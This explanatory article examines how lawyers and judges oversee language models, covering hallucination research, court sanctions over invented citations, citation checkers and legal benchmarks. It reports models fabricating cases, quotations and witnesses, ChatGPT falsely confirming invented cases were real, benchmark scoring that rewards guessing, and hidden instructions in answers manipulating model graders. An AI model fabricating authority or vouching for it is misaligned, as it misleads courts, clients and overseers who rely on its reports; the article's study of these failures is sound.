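# Human Oversight of Language Models in Legal Practice: When Lawyers and Judges Should Rely on Model Outputs

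## What does it mean for a lawyer or judge to oversee a language model?

Human oversight of language models in legal practice is the work lawyers and judges do to check, correct and take responsibility for text that a model has written for them. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Lawyers use these models to find cases, summarise files and draft court papers. Judges have begun to use AI as well. In one recent survey, more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool, according to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts.

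Lawmakers have mostly asked for a human in charge. The EU's AI Act, as summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), calls for overseers who can interpret and override a system's outputs and who stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the system. It is less clear what that person has to do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition of oversight: deliberate human activity, aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and less severe. The overseer, they add, needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough power to do something about it. A partner who signs a brief without having read the cases it cites lacks the understanding, and a clerk who spots an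 error in an order but cannot stop it going out lacks the power.

### How a model writes, and why it can be wrong

When a lawyer types in a question, the model computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, without looking anything up. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, describes a public chatbot's output as the most likely combination of words, but "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

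A model's fluency is therefore poor evidence that its output is true. Case citations follow a regular format of party names, court, year, volume and page. Training text contains many citations, so a model can reproduce the format whether or not the case exists. Output that is false or invented but presented as fact is usually called hallucination.

Researchers now better understand why this happens. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain such errors by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. They prove that after a model's first stage of training, the share of errors in what it generates is at least about twice the share of statements it would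 missort. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can get them right only if the training text contained them often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) work against this by rewarding guesses. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises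 the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. They do not think hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise declined would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to a litigator.

Many legal facts appear in few documents. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow, and generally must follow if it came from a higher court. Textbooks often repeat the famous ones, but an appeal ruling on a drainage easement may appear in only a handful of documents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and precedent that several models, including OpenAI's o3, mentioned in their exam answers. The models got 66.9% of the precedents wrong, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. This gap is consistent with the theory about rare facts,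 though the study was not designed to test it.

### What retrieval changes

Most commercial legal products try to fix this with retrieval-augmented generation. A search component ranks passages from a legal database by how well they match the question, and the software adds the best matches to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The answer can then draw on law that the training text lacked, and the lawyer can open the sources.

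The last step is still prediction, however. The search can miss the passage that matters, and the model can make claims that the passage doesn't support. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight such systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They paired two search methods with four models, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, all since superseded. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall. A reviewer of its GDPR answers would have to check about 18 separate claims per answer on average. Only 1.5% of those claims lacked support, but one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim. Half of those answers contained just one,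 and most of the rest contained two.

These rates are rough. The paper also gives a stricter count, which includes only answers with a claim that the reference material contradicts outright. By the paper's definitions, the stricter count should never exceed the looser one, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code it is 16.6%, double the looser figure of 8.3%.

Retrieval also does little to correct a false premise in a question. One test question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and built an answer on it. On 26 GDPR questions of this kind written by a legal expert, between 11.5% and 53.9% of answers were wrong. Lawyers often build the answer they hope for into their questions, so this weakness probably matters more in practice than its small share of the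 test suggests. More generally, Kalai and colleagues warn that a scoring system that rewards guessing still rewards it when a search finds nothing.

### The tasks, and who answers for them

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what models now do for judges, lawyers and the public. The table groups the professional uses by task, and the right-hand column lists who is accountable if the output is wrong.

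| Task | What the model produces | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A list of authorities (statutes, rules or decisions cited for a legal claim) and an account of each | The lawyer who cites them, or the judge who adopts them |
| Summary | A short version of a contract, transcript or judgment | The lawyer or judge who acts on it |
| Document review | A sorting of files into those the other side should receive and those it should not | The lawyer who signs off the disclosure |
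| Drafting | A contract, advice letter or court filing | The lawyer who signs or sends it |
| Prediction | An estimate of how a court will decide | The lawyer who advises the client on the strength of it |
| Advice on a ruling | A proposed outcome, or comments on a draft judgment | The judge |

No court can fine or disbar a language model, so responsibility for its output falls on the people who use it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". New York's model court rule, which individual judges may adopt, treats the signature on a filing as a certificate that the signer reviewed it. The certificate settles who takes the blame but, as Williams points out, does not establish that relying on the tool was wise. The New York rule also covers people without a lawyer, who are the least able to check their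 filings.

A lawyer's signature matters because of duties that long predate language models. A lawyer owes the court a duty of candour, which forbids knowingly false statements of law or fact and, in many places, requires disclosure of binding authority that hurts the client's case. Courts can sanction lawyers for breaching their duties with a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, or a referral to the professional regulator. They have imposed such penalties on lawyers who submitted fabricated citations without intending to lie.

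Judges generally have a duty to give reasons, so that the losing party knows why they lost and an appeal court has something to review. A language model can write a persuasive justification for either outcome in seconds. A judge who decides first and then uses the model's paragraphs may publish reasons that are legally sound but had no part in the decision.

How hard a model's output is to check depends partly on the kind of law involved. A rule fixes the answer in advance, as when an appeal must arrive within 30 days. A standard leaves the answer to judgment, as when a court may extend that deadline for "good cause". Anyone can use a calendar to check a model's answer about the rule. To check its answer about whether a client's illness amounts to good cause, a reviewer has to weigh the facts and the earlier cases, because there is no text to compare the answer with.

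### Three roles for the human

A lawyer or judge can do the work with a model's help, approve a finished output, or audit a sample of outputs afterward. Writers often describe oversight as a human "in", "on" or "over" the loop, but they use these phrases inconsistently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) suggests asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if no output could then take effect, and a switch if the output would go ahead anyway and the person could only stop or change it.

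A lawyer who drafts with a model and a lawyer who signs a finished draft are both gates in this sense, but they can reach their views differently. Baum and Laux also distinguish judgment that a person forms independently of the system from judgment formed through it. A judge who reads the witness statements and then a machine summary can notice what the summary left out, unlike a judge who reads only the summary. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary therefore requires judges to always read the underlying documents.

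Approval is the oversight role most likely to become a formality. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. Substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough, and both conditions are common in a busy law office.

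Auditing a sample has worked well in technology-assisted review, where lawyers label some documents as relevant or not and a program uses those labels to classify the rest of a very large collection. The lawyers can then sample the results to estimate recall (the share of relevant documents the program found) and precision (the share of its selections that are relevant). This works because the collection is fixed and finite. Williams argues that the method fails for generated documents because each brief is different, so we learn nothing about one by checking another. That seems too strong, since sampling a firm's drafts could estimate how often its tool errs, which is evidence Williams wants someone to collect. But sampling could not certify any one brief, and it does not protect a client whose brief fell outside the sample. Baum and Laux observe that periodic review corrects a system's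 future behaviour but leaves past decisions unchanged.

### Reliance and how it fails

Reliance means acting on a model's output, in whole or in part. Williams, following earlier research on automation, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A solicitor who distrusts chatbots but pastes a model's summary of a lease into an advice letter has relied on that summary.

Overreliance means acting on output that the user should have rejected or checked further. Suppose a model gives the deadline for a claim as two years, and the lawyer files after fourteen months without opening the statute, which allows one year. The lawyer has over-relied on the model, and the client has probably lost the claim.

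Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and stop looking for contrary evidence. A judge may be showing this bias if they read a machine-written note recommending against bail and then skim the defence evidence. Having the final say does not prevent it, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on research in which automation bias and overreliance arose even though a person kept formal authority.

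A tool's influence can also fade. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice. This matters because ignoring a correct output is also a failure. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Measuring it requires tracking separately how often people do each.

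Verification means checking the model's output against the primary source. For a cited case, the lawyer opens the decision in a legal database to confirm that it exists, reads the cited passage to see whether it supports the claim, compares any quotation with the original word for word, and looks for later decisions that overruled the case.

All of this catches errors that appear in the draft. Williams calls these errors of commission and contrasts them with errors of omission, such as failing to mention a controlling case. Nothing in the draft points to an omission, so Williams concludes that the only way to find it is to redo the research. Omissions are easier to find when the reviewer has the whole source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) aims to help reviewers find both omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn pre-trial testimony.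 This is feasible because everything the summary could have left out is in the transcript, whereas a missing precedent could be anywhere in the law reports.

### When is reliance justified?

Whether lawyers and judges are justified in relying on a language model depends on the task, the model and the reviewer. Williams makes this easier to assess by borrowing three factors from risk analysis: how often a tool fails, how severe the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. The failure rate depends on the model and the task together, so a good record in summarising short contracts is little evidence that a model can draft appeals well. Severity depends mostly on what is at stake in the matter. The chance of catching an error depends on the reviewer's knowledge and time, and on whether that kind of error leaves a trace.

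A language model might draft a chronology from a forty-page transcript for review by the lawyer who asked the questions. The same model might list the leading cases in a state where the reviewer has never practised, the evening before a filing deadline. Its error rate might well be the same in both jobs, but relying on it would be reasonable only in the first. Williams objects that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at single points in time, but not how severe the failures are or how easily a reviewer would catch them.

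## What goes wrong when model output reaches a court unchecked, and how often?

When a judge discovers that a lawyer's filing contains a model's mistakes, the judge often writes an order explaining how the mistakes arose, who missed them and what the penalty is. These orders are good evidence of how severe such failures can be, but they are little help in estimating how often models err, which researchers have to measure separately.

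### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador in 2019. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that period, and one of them, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. It invented several decisions, with quotations and citations to further cases. Some of the airlines in them did not exist either. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited the invented decisions.

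Schwartz tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT about them. *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a summary of several sanctions orders by the legal data company Vaquill AI, reports that screenshots in the court record show ChatGPT confirming that one of the cases was real. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, found that Schwartz's accounts of when and why he had asked contradicted one another. ChatGPT answered that the cases "indeed exist" and were available in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. That answer came from the same process of prediction that had produced the cases, so it was not evidence that they existed. A search in either database would have shown within minutes whether they did.

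Avianca's lawyers exposed the problem by telling the court that they could not find several of the cases. Castel could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. They went back to ChatGPT and filed what purported to be the text of all but one. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish".

In June 2023 Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith largely because they "continued to stand by the fake opinions" after the warning. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. Castel ruled against Mata the same day, holding that nothing could pause the treaty's deadline, so the invented opinions probably didn't change the result.

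### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

Later clients have lost more. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers for $12 million over control of the family's Oregon winery, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was licensed in California but not in Oregon. Many courts let an outside lawyer appear in a single case only alongside a locally licensed lawyer, known as local counsel. Timothy Murphy of Portland took that role.

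In Vaquill AI's account, the plaintiffs' first brief, in January 2025, cited two non-existent cases, and their second, on 4 April, cited seven more. The same day, the defendants pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had invented them. Four weeks later the plaintiffs filed a third brief with another six, for a total of 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. In late May they filed amended briefs that dropped the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, without any authority. In one place they removed only the quotation marks. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

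It is still unclear who used the AI tool. The defendants offered evidence that Couvrette, who had often represented herself in court, had probably used it to draft the briefs, and neither Couvrette nor Brigandi rebutted this. Brigandi told the court in July 2026 that he had never used AI. If that is true, he failed to check a client's draft, and the court still penalised him.

In December 2025 Clarke struck the briefs, dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently and fined Brigandi $15,500. Clarke based the fine on rates the Oregon Court of Appeals had set nine days earlier, of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation. In March 2026 Clarke added $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees, bringing the total to $110,204.38. Brigandi had to pay 85% of the fees and Murphy 15%. Clarke went beyond the Oregon rates, reasoning that a lawyer who knows the price of a fake case might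 decide it was worth paying.

Murphy told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs. He had skimmed the first one three days after it was filed and had not reviewed the later ones. Clarke held that choosing to exercise no oversight was a wilful breach of a local rule that requires local counsel to participate meaningfully. But Clarke said the rule does not ordinarily require local counsel to check the lead lawyer's citations. This leaves a gap, because a local lawyer could read every brief, discuss the strategy and still let 15 invented cases through.

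Candour might have saved most of the money in Couvrette. *Parade of Horribles*, an article on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, contrasts it with another Oregon case of 2025, in which a law firm promptly admitted to two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court.

### Two failures of 2026

In both Mata and Couvrette, the opposing lawyers caught the fabrications. That safeguard failed in a suit described in the June 2026 *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the City of Aberdeen over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find four of the cases cited in the city's filings or two of those cited in Withers's. All four lawyers in the suit learned of the problem from Aycock, so neither side seems to have looked up the other's cases.

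Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, drafted with a program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, for the city, used research software built for the places where Williams's firm usually practised. Williams first told the court that Mississippi was not one of those places, then said that it was. The firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output, and most of the training courses Williams attended in 2025 had covered AI. These safeguards failed because Williams didn't open the cases. Wilson claimed not to have known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe this. Eight weeks after apologising in court, Wilson filed more invented authority in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

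Both sides also had local counsel, who had signed the filings. One had discussed the drafts with Wilson but never checked the citations. The other had let Williams add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read. Unlike Clarke in Oregon, Aycock held the local lawyers responsible for the citations, because under the federal rules a signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Aycock fined them $1,000 each and removed them from the case. Aycock fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500 and barred both from the court for two years. The clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

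Williams also argued that the legal claims in the city's filings were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave Williams no credit for this and quoted an Alabama judge who had called the same defence "a stroke of pure luck".

In a New Mexico murder appeal, a lawyer's brief included evidence that ChatGPT had invented. Stephen Aarons represented Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) quotes the court's order, which lists four "wholly fabricated witnesses", two of them police officers. The brief included false testimony from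 a man that Sandoval had threatened him, which on its face hurt Sandoval's case. The brief also misrepresented two real decisions of the court hearing the appeal.

The state's supreme court held Aarons in contempt in September 2026, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. A public defender took over the appeal. ChatGPT had invented witnesses even though Aarons gave it the transcript, so supplying the right documents, which retrieval-augmented generation relies on, does not always prevent fabrication.

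### Which errors a look-up catches

The table sorts these failures into five kinds, which broadly follow the categories that Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, uses in a public database of such cases.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The six cases in the Mississippi suit | Search for the case by name and citation |
| False quotation | Words that the Couvrette briefs attributed to a standard reference work on contract law | Search the source for the exact words |
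| Real authority that does not support the claim | The two decisions misrepresented in the Sandoval brief | Read the decision with the claim in mind |
| Outdated law | An overturned decision cited in Tolbert v. State, a Georgia appeal of January 2026 | Run the case through a citator, which lists later decisions about it, then read those that matter |
| Invented facts | The police officers in the Sandoval brief | Compare each statement with the transcript or exhibits |

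A clerk with database access can catch the first two kinds if they search for both the name and the number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at that volume and page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. Someone who searched only for the number would find a real case and might stop checking.

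Failing to find a case does not prove it is fake. CourtListener, a large free collection of US decisions, had no match for 132 genuine citations in the test set that Liu and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model used as a citation checker, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often checked other sources before deciding. CourtListener also lacks information on whether a case is still good law.

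Misused authority is harder to find. In one Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited a real decision, Blackwell v. Eskin, as requiring plaintiffs to show the precise defamatory words and who had said them, but the decision contains no such ruling. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for something it did not support.

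Software can now do some of this reading. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) took 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and had a model write 3,396 short claims about them. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half and did not address the rest. Given the full decision, the strongest of the seven models tested classified up to 97% of the claims correctly. But models still marked some unsupported claims as supported, and they missed a lack of support more often than a contradiction. That makes sense, because a reader can point to a passage that contradicts a claim but has to read the whole decision to establish that nothing supports it.

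Liu and colleagues' checker had a harder job because it had to find the sources itself. Running on GPT-5, it caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, 95.2% of altered quotations and 52.8% of wrong page references. Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is the hardest error to detect, but their checker missed a larger share of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. About six in ten of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Code, a commercial agent running the newer Claude Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms (about a quarter of its flags) but found only 62.8% of the errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of the brief excerpts, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary briefs with fewer errors.

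### What a count of decisions can show

Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin does include some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI and filings in which AI did no harm.

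The total has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 in late December 2025, with roughly 90% of the decisions written that year. Charlotin was then adding five or six a day, up from two or three in September. Demir reports that the total had reached 2,203 by 19 October 2026, including 1,264 decisions from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, over 200 more than the database had held in late December. Charlotin evidently kept finding older decisions, so the figure for 2026 will probably keep rising after the year ends.

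The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it doesn't record how many filings were written with a model's help or how many of those contained errors. It misses every fake citation that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but ignored. The total rises when more people use models or when judges become more suspicious, even if the models improve.

In a run of 50 decisions from January 2026 that Charlotin lists, more than half (28) involved people representing themselves, while 21 involved lawyers and one involved a prosecutor. One of the lawyers had taken a non-existent citation from Bloomberg Law, an established legal database. The court did not sanction the lawyer because the error was inadvertent.

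The count is more useful as a measure of the burden on courts. Bloomberg Government quotes a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, who works in one of the busiest courts in the country and had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". Two judges have added to the problem by publishing faulty rulings of their own.

### How often models get the law wrong

Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general-purpose models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, specific questions about US federal cases, such as what the case with a given citation had decided. The models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools that used retrieval, some of them marketed as hallucination-free, and found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors have since replaced the models behind these tools, but lawyers and litigants still use such tools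 without checking their output. Demir describes a New York federal case of October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Liu and colleagues measured what happens when a model drafts a brief and can choose which cases to cite, which neither of those studies did. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The researchers looked up all of the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number.

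The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o released in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. These are minimum figures, because a real case cited for a false claim counted as correct.

Even when the rate of fakes per citation is low, a document with many citations is more likely to contain one. The models in this study averaged about eleven citations per document. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a filing with ten citations would contain at least one fake about half the time (1 − 0.9343¹⁰ ≈ 0.49). At GPT-4o's best rate, the chance would be about 12%. Fake citations probably cluster in some documents, so the true share of filings with at least one is likely to be lower in both cases.

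It is unclear why the rate rose again. One possible reason is that newer models cite more obscure cases, which are harder to get right, as Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each. But GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105, and still had the lowest error rate, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. The results do show that a newer model is not necessarily safer, but eight models from one company are weak evidence for so general a claim, and the latest of them still made about a quarter as many errors as GPT-3.5.

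Demir tested models available in October 2026, but on a narrower task. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited another case, with the description of that case's holding (what it decided) removed. The model had to pick the right holding from a list. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding in 37.8% of those questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, in 85.6%. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They picked a wrong holding in between 30.1% and 60.8% of the same questions.

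These percentages do not measure how often models make such errors in legal drafting. Demir deliberately set questions whose answers were missing and used low-cost models at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models with time to reason might do better. Still, the situation is familiar to litigators. Mata's lawyers needed a case to support a weak argument, and a lawyer who asks a model which case best supports a point may get a confident answer even if no case supports it.

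## What do legal benchmark scores show, and what do they leave out?

Demir's test, in which models had to pick the right holding from a list, is a small benchmark. Researchers build a benchmark by choosing the tasks, deciding what counts as a good answer and setting a rule for scoring the answers. Each choice affects the score, so a lawyer who hears that a tool scored 88% also needs to know what the tasks were and who marked the answers.

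### How answers become scores

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark. *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,385 multiple-choice questions based on recent Chinese exam questions and court cases. They cover seven areas, including legal reasoning, court practice, ethics and the effects of law on society. Six legal professionals averaged about 88%, while the best of the 12 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, averaged about 64%.

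The gap between model and professional scores varied widely by area. DeepSeek-R1 scored 46% on applying the law to facts, where the professionals scored 89%. On ethics it scored 71% to their 85%, the narrowest gap of the seven areas, yet Liu, Luo and colleagues name ethics as one of the areas where models fall furthest short. The way they made the questions may explain the discrepancy. A model wrote the ethics and social-impact questions, law students checked them, and each question had four options with a single correct answer. Lawyers seldom face ethical problems in that form. The ethics questions may also be easier to guess, since one of the smallest models in the study scored 56% on them and only 36% on application.

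Exam essays are closer to legal work. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 81 practice cases from a German state-exam course, each requiring a complete written opinion. The reference solutions run to about 7,000 words. Scores ranged from 4.81 to 76.42 out of 100. Software cannot mark such essays by counting the words they share with the reference, because two sound answers may use different words. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal writing, reports a study of legal summaries in which a standard word-overlap measure correlated with experts' scores at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

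Human markers are not a fixed standard either. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that goes up to 18.

One remedy is a rubric, a list of the points an answer should contain and the marks each one earns. Another is pairwise preference, in which the marker reads two answers and picks the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as drafting a client email about a merger agreement. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' pairwise choices for each task, the resulting order almost always matched the intended one, with an average rank correlation of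 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. The pairwise choices also took less than half as long.

Pooling choices makes the method look more reliable than any one lawyer. A single pairwise choice favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The better answers were also nearly always longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after the model had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The rewritten answers may have contained more useful material, so the drop doesn't prove that lawyers reward padding, but a preference score is hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers were.

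Lawyers' time is expensive (the marking for JudgmentBench took about 242 hours), so developers often have another model do the marking. This can work well when the model has detailed instructions. Nagl describes a study in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, marked German public-law exams. When it had the instructor's marking scheme and sample solution, its agreement with human markers was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as the human markers' agreement with one another. When it had neither document, the figure was 0.58. But there were only 16 public-law scripts, and on criminal-law scripts the higher of the two figures was 0.60.

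Model graders have weaknesses that human markers mostly lack. Across several rubric-based graders, instructions hidden in an answer manipulated the grade in 56.9% of attacks on average. Nagl also warns against treating correlation with human marks as accuracy. A grader that gave every script three points too many would correlate perfectly with the human marks. This would not affect a ranking of tools, but it could pass a candidate who should have failed.

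### When each step depends on the last

Most benchmarks score each question separately, but a judge's early mistakes carry over into the later stages of a case. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows 1,000 Chinese civil cases about traffic accidents through four stages: classifying the claim, identifying what the parties dispute, giving reasons based on the facts and the law, and deciding the result. It splits these stages into nine scored subtasks.

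On the simple cases, Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, scored 0.982 for classifying the claim and 0.919 for writing the reasons. It scored only 0.535 for citing the right statutory articles, which was still the best result of the ten models. To estimate how often a model would get everything right, Chen and colleagues multiply its nine scores. Gemini 3 Pro again had the highest result, but it was only 7.9%, even though the researchers had given it the correct inputs at every stage.

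The 7.9% figure is better read as an index than as a forecast, because multiplying the scores assumes that errors in different subtasks are unrelated. Several of the nine scores also measure how closely the model's text resembles the court's, and a model that scores 0.919 for resemblance has not necessarily failed in 8% of cases. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro without the correct inputs, about half of its first failures came at the second stage, where it had to identify what the parties disagreed about.

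Suppose a model has to find the governing statute, extract the relevant dates, calculate a deadline and draft a notice, and gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole job right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). That figure would be 90% if all the errors fell in the same difficult files, and 60% if no two ever fell in the same file. To reach 90% with independent errors, the model would have to get each step right about 97.4% of the time. A reviewer who caught and corrected half the errors after each step would raise the total from 66% to about 81%.

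An average over the steps can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Kimi-K2, a 2025 model, scored higher than any other model at determining the result of JurisBench's simple cases (0.807), but it scored only 0.117 at classifying the claim. It did well at determining the result because the researchers had supplied the classification, which it would probably have got wrong.

### High scores and professional acceptance

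Lawyers who want to join the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts sit an official exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates. In the multiple-choice part, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet was too slow to finish, and answered 20 of the 30 questions it attempted correctly.

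The candidates then had to write a judgment. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments. Karp and colleagues separately had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mark them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 30 | 90 |
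| Bielik 2.6 (2025) | 8 | 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave all three judgments zero and GPT-4o gave each of them 28 points out of 30. Claude 4 Sonnet had cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not part of the case. The committee members admitted that the better judgments had looked sound at first, and one comment on GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

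*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on India's public law exams and found a similar split between formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, beat the average of the top human scorers on all four multiple-choice exams. On the exam for junior judges in Delhi, it averaged 182.5 out of 200, compared with 162.7 for the top scorers.

The study also tested models on the written exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five lawyers who had already qualified marked the models' answers and those of the top candidate of 2023, without knowing which were which. All five gave the human a higher total across three papers. They criticised the models for leaving out controlling precedents, straying from the question and opening with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record". The researchers dropped the fourth paper, on drafting,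 after a trial run in which an examiner called Gemini 2.5 Pro's draft "not evaluable" because it ignored the court's required format. The model had no template to work from, so this failure may be due more to the set-up than to the model's legal ability.

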